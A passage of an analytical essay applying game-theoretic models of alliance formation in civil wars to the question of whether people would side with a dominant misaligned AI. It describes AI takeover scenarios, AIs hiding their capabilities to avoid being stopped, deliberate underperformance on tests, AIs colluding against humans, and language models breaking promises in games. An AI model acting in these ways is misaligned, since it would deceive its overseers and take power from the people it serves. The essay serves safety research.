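If A and B ally, their combined strength is 0.85. Raising this to the power 1.3 gives a fighting strength of about 0.810, compared with about 0.085 for C. A and B therefore win with a probability of 0.810 / (0.810 + 0.085), or 90.5 percent. B supplies 29.4 percent of their strength and receives that share of the spoils if they win, so its expected share is 0.905 × 0.294, or 26.6 percent. The other figures in the table come from the same calculation.

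| Arrangement | A expects | B expects | C expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fight separately | 67.3% | 21.6% | 11.1% |
| B and C ally | 62.9% | 23.2% | 13.9% |
| A and B ally | 63.9% | 26.6% | 9.5% |
| A and C ally | 64.5% | 19.3% | 16.1% |
| All three ally | 60.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% |

B does better allied with C than alone, and best allied with A. C would also rather ally with A than with B. If promises are reliable, neither of the weaker groups has a reason to choose the other over A, the dominant side.

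A would rather fight alone against divided opponents. An alliance with B raises A's chance of being on the winning side from 67.3 to 90.5 percent, but A must give B 29.4 percent of the spoils, which outweighs the gain. A loses less by allying with C, but still does worse than if everyone fought separately.

An alliance can still help A by keeping B and C from uniting. If they unite, A's expected share falls to 62.9 percent, less than it would get with either of them as an ally. Schweller describes the same motive among states, where a conqueror already stronger than its opponents may let a weaker state take some of the spoils in return for staying out of a rival coalition. He thinks Hitler encouraged Italy, the Soviet Union, Japan, Hungary and Bulgaria to profit from German conquests for this reason.

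Steinwand and Metternich's equilibria do not include this kind of defensive alliance. Each player compares its position with what it would get by fighting alone if the other players' choices stayed the same. If A drops B in the three-player example, it expects B to fight alone, whereas a cautious A would worry that B might join C.

By the figures in the table, A should ally with C only if it thinks there is more than about a 63 percent chance that B and C will otherwise unite, and with B only if it puts that chance above about 77 percent. Either alliance would leave the remaining group isolated, but A gives up less by allying with C. A dominant side that wants to prevent a rival coalition may therefore do best to recruit its weakest opponent.

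A could also offer B less than the proportional rule requires. Suppose B accepts a quarter of the spoils from a joint victory instead of 29.4 percent. A would then expect 67.9 percent and B 22.6 percent, and both would do better than if everyone fought separately. B would do better still by allying with C, if C was willing, because it could then expect 23.2 percent. But A's offer would attract B if B had quarrelled with C, as rival rebel groups often have. This is one reason a dominant government might hire militias even though it could win without them, and it fits Seymour's account of weaker groups that settle for money or help against a local enemy.

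An enforceable promise of equal shares would not solve the problem. A would refuse because it would have to give half the spoils to a much weaker partner. B would also refuse to ally with C, because half of their joint expected gain is 18.6 percent and B can expect 21.6 percent by fighting alone. C would accept but would have no partner. Binding promises make alliances easier only if they also let the stronger partner keep a larger share.

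### How likely payment has to be

These figures assume that A will give its allies their promised shares, but the commitment problem means it may not. Suppose A keeps its promise with probability p and otherwise gives B nothing. B's expected share from joining A is then 26.6 percent times p. An alliance with C offers B 23.2 percent, and B could secure that share more easily because it would be the stronger partner. B should refuse A if p is below 23.2 / 26.6, or about 87 percent.

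If C will not ally with B, B's alternative is to fight alone for 21.6 percent, and the minimum falls to about 81 percent. A weak group may therefore join a side it only partly trusts because its other possible partners have turned it away.

C has less reason to resist. It would be the weaker partner in either alliance, so it could not rely on B any more than on A to keep a promise. A offers it 16.1 percent and B offers 13.9, so C should choose A unless it thinks A is less than about 86 percent as likely as B to keep its promise. The weakest group may therefore be the first to join the dominant side, even though it has the least power to enforce a bargain.

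These conclusions depend heavily on α. If α is 3, the stronger side wins much more reliably, and A beats an alliance of B and C 77 percent of the time instead of 63. B then expects 29.3 percent from joining A if A gives B its share, but only 14.3 percent from an alliance with C, so B should join A if the chance of receiving that share is above about 49 percent. But A would no longer ally with B, even to keep B from joining C, because A expects 70.2 percent with B and 77.1 percent against B and C together.

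The more certain A is to win, the weaker the promise B should be willing to accept, and the less reason A has to promise anything. If A were sure to win whatever B did, even a small chance of reward would be better for B than resisting, unless resistance could achieve something else.

This reasoning treats betrayal and defeat as equally bad because B gets nothing in either case, but betrayal may be worse. A defeated group might survive in a remote area, while an ally that has let A's troops into its territory might not survive a betrayal. B should then demand a better chance of payment than the formula gives. But groups that resist a dominant side usually lose lives, and a group that could avoid those losses by joining might accept a lower chance.

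### When the winner can remove its partners

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, players cannot rely on promises of later payment. Players with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 all stay together, because in any pair the stronger would go on to remove the weaker. If the strongest player has 10 instead of 5, it can beat the other two, whose combined strength is 7, so it removes them both and keeps everything.

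In this second case, neither weaker player can save itself by choosing a side. If the player with 3 helps the player with 10, it will soon have to face that player alone. If it helps the player with 4, both will lose. The strongest player does not need help and cannot credibly promise to reward a player that helps it.

The change is abrupt. Against opponents with strengths of 3 and 4, a player with a strength of 6 has 46 percent of the total and still has to share, while a player with a strength of 8 has 53 percent and takes everything.

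Strengths are fixed in the model, but its logic can be extended to a case where the strongest player is growing from 6 to 8. The player with 4 would want to attack while there was still time. The player with 3 would have little reason to help, since whoever won would probably eliminate it. The weaker players' fear of each other, which kept all three together in the original model, could then keep them from stopping the strongest from becoming dominant.

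Few real armies can be this sure of winning. In the previous example, where α was 1.3, A had 60 percent of the strength but only a 63 percent chance of beating B and C together. A side this unsure of winning might keep its promises because it could need allies again. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, 53 percent of the strength is enough to make victory certain, and the winner never needs anyone again. How much a group should fear the dominant side therefore depends on how reliably strength brings victory and whether the winner will have other enemies to fight afterwards, as well as on whether that side has over half the strength.

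### Choosing before the winner is clear

The arguments so far assume that each group knows how strong the others are. In Powell's *Taking Sides in Wars of Attrition* (2017), two opponents fight until one gives up, and neither knows how long the other is willing to continue. A third party can join either of them. It cares which one wins and, if it takes sides, wants to have joined the winner. While it waits, the war may hurt it or benefit it, as it would benefit a militia that lives by collecting tolls.

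Powell identifies a "boomerang" effect that tends to make the third party's choice unpredictable and coalitions unstable. If everybody expects the third party to join A, B has more reason to give up, and probably will if it is only moderately determined. If B is still fighting months later, it is probably very determined, which makes it more likely to win and more attractive as an ally. The expectation that the third party would join A has therefore strengthened the case for joining B.

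A third party that strongly prefers A will join A anyway, but a small change in beliefs might reverse the decision of one that is nearly indifferent. Clear dominance should make the choice easier, because few people would expect a much weaker B to outlast A. Uncertainty matters most earlier, when one side has begun to pull ahead but nobody can tell whether it will become dominant.

Powell also warns that selection may bias estimates of how much intervention affects a war. If third parties tend to join a side that was already likely to win, winners will have more allies than losers even when the allies made little difference. The same problem arises with armed groups that switch sides. When several groups defect to the eventual winner, their defections may have caused its victory, or they may have defected because they correctly expected it to win.

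DeScioli and Kimbrough (2018), in *Alliance Formation in a Side-Taking Experiment*, tested how people choose sides when real money is at stake. Eight players had a series of disputes, each between two of them over a prize they could not divide. The other players took sides, and the disputant with more supporters won. Players chose sides by ranking their loyalty to everyone else in the group, and they automatically supported whichever disputant they had ranked higher.

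Participants formed alliances quickly, and formed more when they knew more about one another's loyalties. DeScioli and Kimbrough saw little evidence that participants tried to bandwagon when they could not communicate. When participants could send public chat messages, some groups agreed to take the same side in each dispute, which avoided the costs of fighting. They also took turns at the top of the ranking to equalize everyone's earnings.

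In this game a player's strength came entirely from supporters, so nobody was dominant before the others had chosen. Players who wanted to join the winner had to know whom the rest would support, and the chat let them agree on that. In a civil war, the fall of a city or a well-known commander's defection could have a similar effect by changing what everyone expects the others to do. The experiment is weaker evidence about joining a side that could win without any supporters, because its rules did not allow such a side.

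## Would the same logic keep people from joining a dominant AI?

Riker's size principle and Christia's argument about strong partners both seem to count against joining a dominant AI. A misaligned AI much stronger than everyone else would be an extremely dangerous partner, and any coalition that included it would be larger than necessary. People might therefore refuse to side with it, whatever it offered. This is an inference from the two theories, since neither Riker nor Christia wrote about AI, and whether it holds depends on how strong the AI has become.

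The answer also depends on whether the AI needs human help. *AI-enabled coups*, the summary of a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, points out that even dictators today rely on soldiers and civil servants. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that as hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos model spread, the smallest coalition able to cause political disruption will shrink. Both works are about people who use AI to take power. An AI acting for itself would presumably also need fewer human helpers as it became more capable, until it needed none and was a minimum winning coalition by itself.

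### While the AI needs allies

Suppose an AI takes C's place in the war among A, B and C. A and B are human groups, perhaps governments. The AI starts with 25 percent of the total strength and grows, while A remains one and a half times as strong as B. Gamson's rule then gives B the following choices.

| AI's strength | A's strength | B's strength | B's share with A | B's share with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
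| 25 | 45 | 30 | 40% | 54.5% |
| 45 | 33 | 22 | 40% | 32.8% |
| 60 | 24 | 16 | none, because they lose | 21.1% |

At first B should join the AI, because the AI is weaker than A and would leave B more of the spoils. So the theory predicts that some groups will help a misaligned AI while it is one contender among several. Seymour's account suggests that these could include a government that is losing to a neighbour, which may care more about the AI's help against that neighbour than about what the AI will do later.

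B should change sides when the AI overtakes A, which happens at 37.5 percent. From then on, the AI is a more dangerous partner than A and would leave B a smaller share. A and B can still beat the AI together until it reaches 50 percent, which requires it to grow by two-thirds relative to the two of them combined. If its relative strength doubled every year, that would take about nine months. Alliances in Christia's wars changed about once every three years on average, so human groups might well react too late.

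People might also misjudge the AI's strength. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses bargaining theory to ask whether people and AI could remain useful to each other. In one of the models, people would stop a highly capable AI if they recognised its capability, so such an AI hides it whenever the drawbacks of hiding are small enough. An aligned AI would have the same reason to hide, so concealment does not prove misalignment. Researchers have got language models to underperform deliberately on capability tests. To B, an AI that hid its strength would look like an ideal ally, weak enough to be safe. Armed groups bluff too, but their troops and territory are harder to conceal.

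*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes similar choices for states in a race between superpowers to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It predicts that a country that can see it is losing will attack the leader's AI programme before it is too late. Weaker states may instead ally with the superpower they expect to win, a strategy the article calls the "Vassal's Wager". They would have no recourse if the winner later violated their sovereignty. A sequel, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, recommends that these states band together under a binding agreement. Christia's reasoning favours this plan as long as the weaker states have a real chance of stopping the leader. But states that make the Vassal's Wager are joining a government that controls its AI, and a weak state may find it easier to trust an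 old ally than an AI with unknown goals.

### Once the AI can win alone

At 60 percent the AI is dominant, so the theory predicts accommodation or exclusion, as it did when A was dominant. B would like to join for 21.1 percent of the spoils, but the AI has little reason to admit B.

Fear of the AI matters less at this stage, even though the AI is more dangerous than before. In the earlier war, B needed about an 87 percent chance of being rewarded before it would join the dominant side. Against an AI that was certain to win, that threshold would fall almost to zero. If the AI treated its helpers and its opponents equally badly, B would gain nothing by joining, but resisting would not save it either. Others are therefore most likely to be reluctant to join when the AI is the strongest party but can still lose.

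How much the AI would offer people depends on how much it still needs them. In Mohseni's main model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and an AI that does not care about people gives them only what their cooperation is worth to it. Suppose AI technology makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so that people need a fifth of them to live as well as they did before AI. If the AI could produce 70 percent as much without people, their cooperation would be worth 30 percent of its output, so it would still gain from cooperating if it left them that fifth. If it could produce 90 percent as much without them, their cooperation would be worth only 10 percent, which is less than the fifth they need.

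Capability and independence are separate in this model, so an AI could be far more capable than people and still depend on them to make its chips. Mohseni uses horses to show what can happen when such dependence ends. Most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

### One person is not an armed group

So far B has been a group large enough to decide who wins, but one person adds almost no strength to an AI and takes almost nothing from anyone else's share. Under the size principle, then, the AI has no reason to turn that person away, and the person has no reason to stay out.

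A single helper resembles the Colombian guerrilla who deserts more than the commander who brings hundreds of men. The helper's decision depends on the pay, the risk of getting caught and perhaps a grievance against an employer or a government. Each person may fear a world run by the AI, but refusing to help does little to prevent it if somebody else accepts. Patronage explains such decisions better than the search for a winning coalition does.

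Some individuals matter much more, such as an engineer with access to a data centre or an official who can authorise the use of a weapon, but even they may have little bargaining power. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy the same help from any of several identical groups, each supplier gets no more than it would have had without a deal. Ten engineers with the same access would undercut one another, while one with unique access could ask for a great deal. A minister's staff might also refuse to follow the minister in siding with the AI, as fighters have refused to follow their commanders.

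### If the spoils grow

AI might make the economy grow so much that Riker's zero-sum condition no longer holds. If the economy grew to a hundred times its present size, one percent of it would equal everything people produce now. An AI could then reward many allies without giving up much, and those allies would have less reason to keep others out.

Mohseni accepts that growth makes it possible to satisfy people with a small share of resources, but points out that this gives an indifferent AI no reason to do so. If the AI can always use more resources, anything it leaves to people is a loss to it. If its wants are limited, or it can meet them without taking what people already have, people may keep what they have.

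Control is also harder to share than wealth. If people want to be able to correct or shut down the AI, more economic output will not give them that ability. The armed groups Christia studies want political power as well as a living, so part of the contest would still be zero-sum for them.

### Why a winning AI could break its promises

An AI that wanted human allies would have to promise them something. The commitment problem would be worse than it is between armed groups, because the AI's helpers would have no force comparable to the fighters Malik used to punish the Taliban. Like Mazari after he was disarmed, they would depend on what the winner chose to do.

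*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay on the If Anyone Builds It website by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a hypothetical young AI that people could still shut down. The AI promises that if people let it become superintelligent, it will spend a significant part of the universe's resources on a future they would like. The essay gives two reasons to refuse. First, evolution gave people a dislike of cheating that persists even when cheating would benefit them, and training is unlikely to produce the same dislike in an AI. Second, nobody could punish the AI once it was superintelligent, so it would lose resources and gain nothing by keeping its promise.

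The essay allows that an AI might be able to bind itself, but people could not tell whether it had. The AI could be lying, or it could be sincerely wrong about how its more capable successor would decide. Few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four. A new commander may also break his predecessor's bargains, but other groups usually know enough about him to guess whether he will.

The historical examples in the essay are less one-sided than its conclusion. The East India Company helped Mir Jafar, who commanded Bengal's forces, become the province's ruler, but soon the Company effectively ruled Bengal itself. European colonists broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. But the essay acknowledges that some Europeans mostly kept their treaties and that many rulers rewarded foreign supporters generously. Staniland noted that winners of civil wars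 vary in the same way. The essay's confident prediction that an AI would betray its helpers depends on its claim that an AI will lack whatever restrained the human winners who kept their word.

An AI might also care about people to some degree. In Mohseni's model, an AI that no longer needs people can still leave them as well off as before if it gives their welfare enough weight. The weight required approaches 100 percent as the AI becomes more capable if it can always use more resources, but much less may be enough if its goals can be satisfied.

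Competition among AIs could remove those that keep their promises. Mohseni assumes that variants of an AI spread in proportion to the resources they keep. An honest variant that leaves people 20 percent then loses ground to a misaligned one that leaves them nothing, unless penalties take at least 20 percent from the misaligned one on average. If the monitors come from the same population of AIs, enforcement weakens as misaligned variants spread. If the average penalty starts at 40 percent, honest variants lose out once more than half the population is misaligned.

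### How language models treat promises now

In experiments, current language models often break promises, though not necessarily more often than people do. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, built a game in which four players fight over a map of 12 territories. Each player has a secret objective of taking two regions, and players can make non-binding private deals. Forty people played 82 games in total, each against three language models, and the models also played one another from the same starting positions.

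The people kept 65.4 percent of their agreements and the models 70.2 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the best players, kept 77.7 percent, significantly more than the people did. When O'Neill and colleagues told models to deal with only one opponent, they kept 77 percent of their agreements instead of 70.6, perhaps because they expected to need the same partner again. When the researchers encouraged deception, the models kept 62.2 percent and won 32.7 percent of their games, up from 22.2. Betrayal helped players win this game, but a player who could not negotiate at all won only 12.3 percent of the time.

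Models were less reliable in games they played only once. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, told nine models what they and the other players had publicly promised to do, then let them choose their actions in private. Across six games, the models broke their promise in 56.6 percent of scenarios, usually without acknowledging it in their written reasoning. Because the researchers had assigned the promises, the models may not have treated them as their own.

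In a related experiment, described in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three models made private plans and then public announcements over ten rounds of play. When a model departed from its announcement, it had usually planned to do so. But the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another, so it is risky to infer how an AI would treat its allies after a victory from how it treats them while it still needs them.

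The length of a game can matter as much. *So Long Sucker* reports 162 games that four models played in January 2026, under rules that force the eventual winner to betray an ally. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B won 67 percent of the short games but only 10 percent of the long ones, while Gemini 3 Flash won 9 percent of the short games and 90 percent of the long ones. A player who judged the models by their short games would have misjudged which was the more dangerous ally in a long one.

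*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) looks more directly at how models choose partners. Six agents based on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 formed groups to answer questions correctly, in 400 trials for each set of conditions. The groups had no defeated opponents whose property they could divide, so the experiment cannot show whether models look for the smallest winning coalition.

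### What could make a promise credible

Most proposals for deals between people and AIs cover the opposite case, in which people pay a weak misaligned AI for its help. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* discusses AIs that are too weak to have a good chance of taking over but might help people stop stronger ones. Such an AI can't be sure that people will pay, so people have to offer it more to make up for that risk.

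The same arithmetic applies when an AI asks a person for help. Someone who thinks the AI has a 10 percent chance of paying should ask for ten times what they would accept from a reliable partner. But an AI that doesn't intend to pay can just as easily promise a hundred times as much, so a generous offer is poor evidence of good faith.

#### Payment in advance

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours payments that the AI can check at once and people cannot take back, but warns that money in an AI's account may be worth little if people can later seize it. A human helper could ask for the same kind of payment. But once the AI was in control, it could seize any wealth it had given them, so they could be sure only of what they had already used or enjoyed.

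A trustee would not solve this problem. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* suggests that people make their promise to a human trustee, who could enforce it in court for the AI's benefit. The proposal says this fails if a seizure of power destroys the legal system. An AI could offer its helpers a similar contract, but its own victory might destroy the courts needed to enforce it.

Payment in advance can still work for help the AI has not yet received. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models an AI that people cannot punish and that has only one chance to take what they have. They respond by producing no more than they need to live. The AI cannot steal goods that do not exist, so it has to pay first if it wants more. Suppose trade is worth 100 to the AI and leaving people alone is worth 60. It will pay if it values a gain in the next period at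 60 percent or more of the same gain now. A helper could withhold work in the same way, at least until the AI had what it needed or found someone else to provide it.

#### Needing people later

An AI that expects to make more bargains has a reason to keep its earlier ones. While it was recruiting, it might reward its first helpers well so that others would join. After victory it would no longer have that reason, and it could take those rewards back. The last groups to join would be especially at risk, because by then the AI would have almost nobody left to recruit.

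Thompson argues that even an AI without rivals might restrain itself if it had a lasting interest in what people produce. Suppose it could either take everything, gaining 100 this year but only 10 a year afterwards because people stop producing, or collect a tax worth 40 every year. The tax is better for the AI if it values next year's gains at least two-thirds as much as this year's. Thompson expects an AI with no natural lifespan to be that patient, and warns that designing AIs to care only about the short term could make a powerful one more predatory.

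This gives the AI a reason to keep productive people alive whether or not they helped it win, so it gives nobody a particular reason to join. It also applies only if human work remains worth having. Thompson thinks it might, because an AI could leave simpler tasks to people even if it could do them better itself. Mohseni objects to such arguments on the grounds that people would need to add more than the resources they use could produce without them.

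#### Promises that others can check

AI systems might become better than people at making binding commitments. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of an AI that commits itself to erasing any private information it receives. AIs could also carry out complicated agreements that would be hard to write into an ordinary contract. The same ability would make their threats more believable, which could make extortion easier.

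Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have shown how such commitments might work between computer programs. Their program FairBot cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it, and any two FairBots cooperate. But each program has to be able to read and understand the other's code. *If Anyone Builds It* concludes that two superintelligent AIs might be able to make such commitments to each other, but that people could not predict what an AI would decide once it became superintelligent. People who could not check an AI's promise themselves would need another AI to check it, and would have to trust that one.

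### If there are several AIs

Several powerful AIs could restore the balance that one dominant AI would remove. In another of Thompson's models, people can move some of their production to a rival if the local AI takes too much, so the AIs have a reason to take less. This works only if people can leave and the AIs do not collude.

The size principle suggests that weaker AIs would want human allies. Suppose one AI has 48 percent of the strength, a second has 42 and people have 10. The second AI can win with either partner. Under Gamson's rule, it keeps 80.8 percent of the spoils if it wins with people and 46.7 percent if it wins with the first AI. People are also much less able than the first AI to harm it afterwards.

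Others expect the AIs to side with each other. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* disputes the hope that people could play AIs off against each other just because the AIs' goals differ. *Why do they collude with each other* adds that AIs would probably find a way to communicate, and that people are unlikely to make them a believable offer of a large share of future resources. Once AIs are capable enough, people might also be unable to tell which ones were honest about the others.

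The risk of defeat makes an alliance between the AIs more plausible than Gamson's rule alone suggests. With α set to 3 in the earlier formula for battles, the second AI and its human allies would win only 56 percent of the time, so its expected share would be 45.2 percent. If it joined the stronger AI instead, the two would almost certainly beat people, and its expected share would be 46.6 percent, provided its partner kept the deal. Fear of the stronger AI would normally outweigh such a small advantage. But if the AIs could check each other's commitments, they would have less to fear from each other than armed groups do.

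### Leverage that people keep

Forethought, a research organisation, considers how states that might fall far behind the leader in AI could protect themselves, as Christia's weaker groups must when they have no outside guarantee. It suggests that they build factories, robots and semiconductor plants useful to a powerful AI, and keep nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. The leader could also make its promises more believable by putting its data centres where others could easily attack them. Forethought also wants to ensure that the superintelligence refuses to crush weaker states. States could not rely on a misaligned AI to refuse, but it might still need factories and be deterred by the threat of attacks on its data centres.

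Mohseni's model shows how such leverage could fade. People stay as well off as before only if the value of their cooperation plus the damage they could do exceeds the share of resources they need. Suppose they need a fifth of all resources, and the AI would lose a tenth of its output without their cooperation. They must then be able to destroy more than another tenth. If the AI's output grows tenfold and the damage people can do stays the same, damage that was once a tenth of output becomes a hundredth.

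Mohseni therefore recommends building ways to bind an AI to future terms while people can still stop it from becoming more capable and independent, because the AI would have more bargaining power in any later agreement. Control of chips and data centres could help, but it would give bargaining power only to the people who held them. Everyone else would then have to worry about how those people, as well as the AI, treated their weaker allies.
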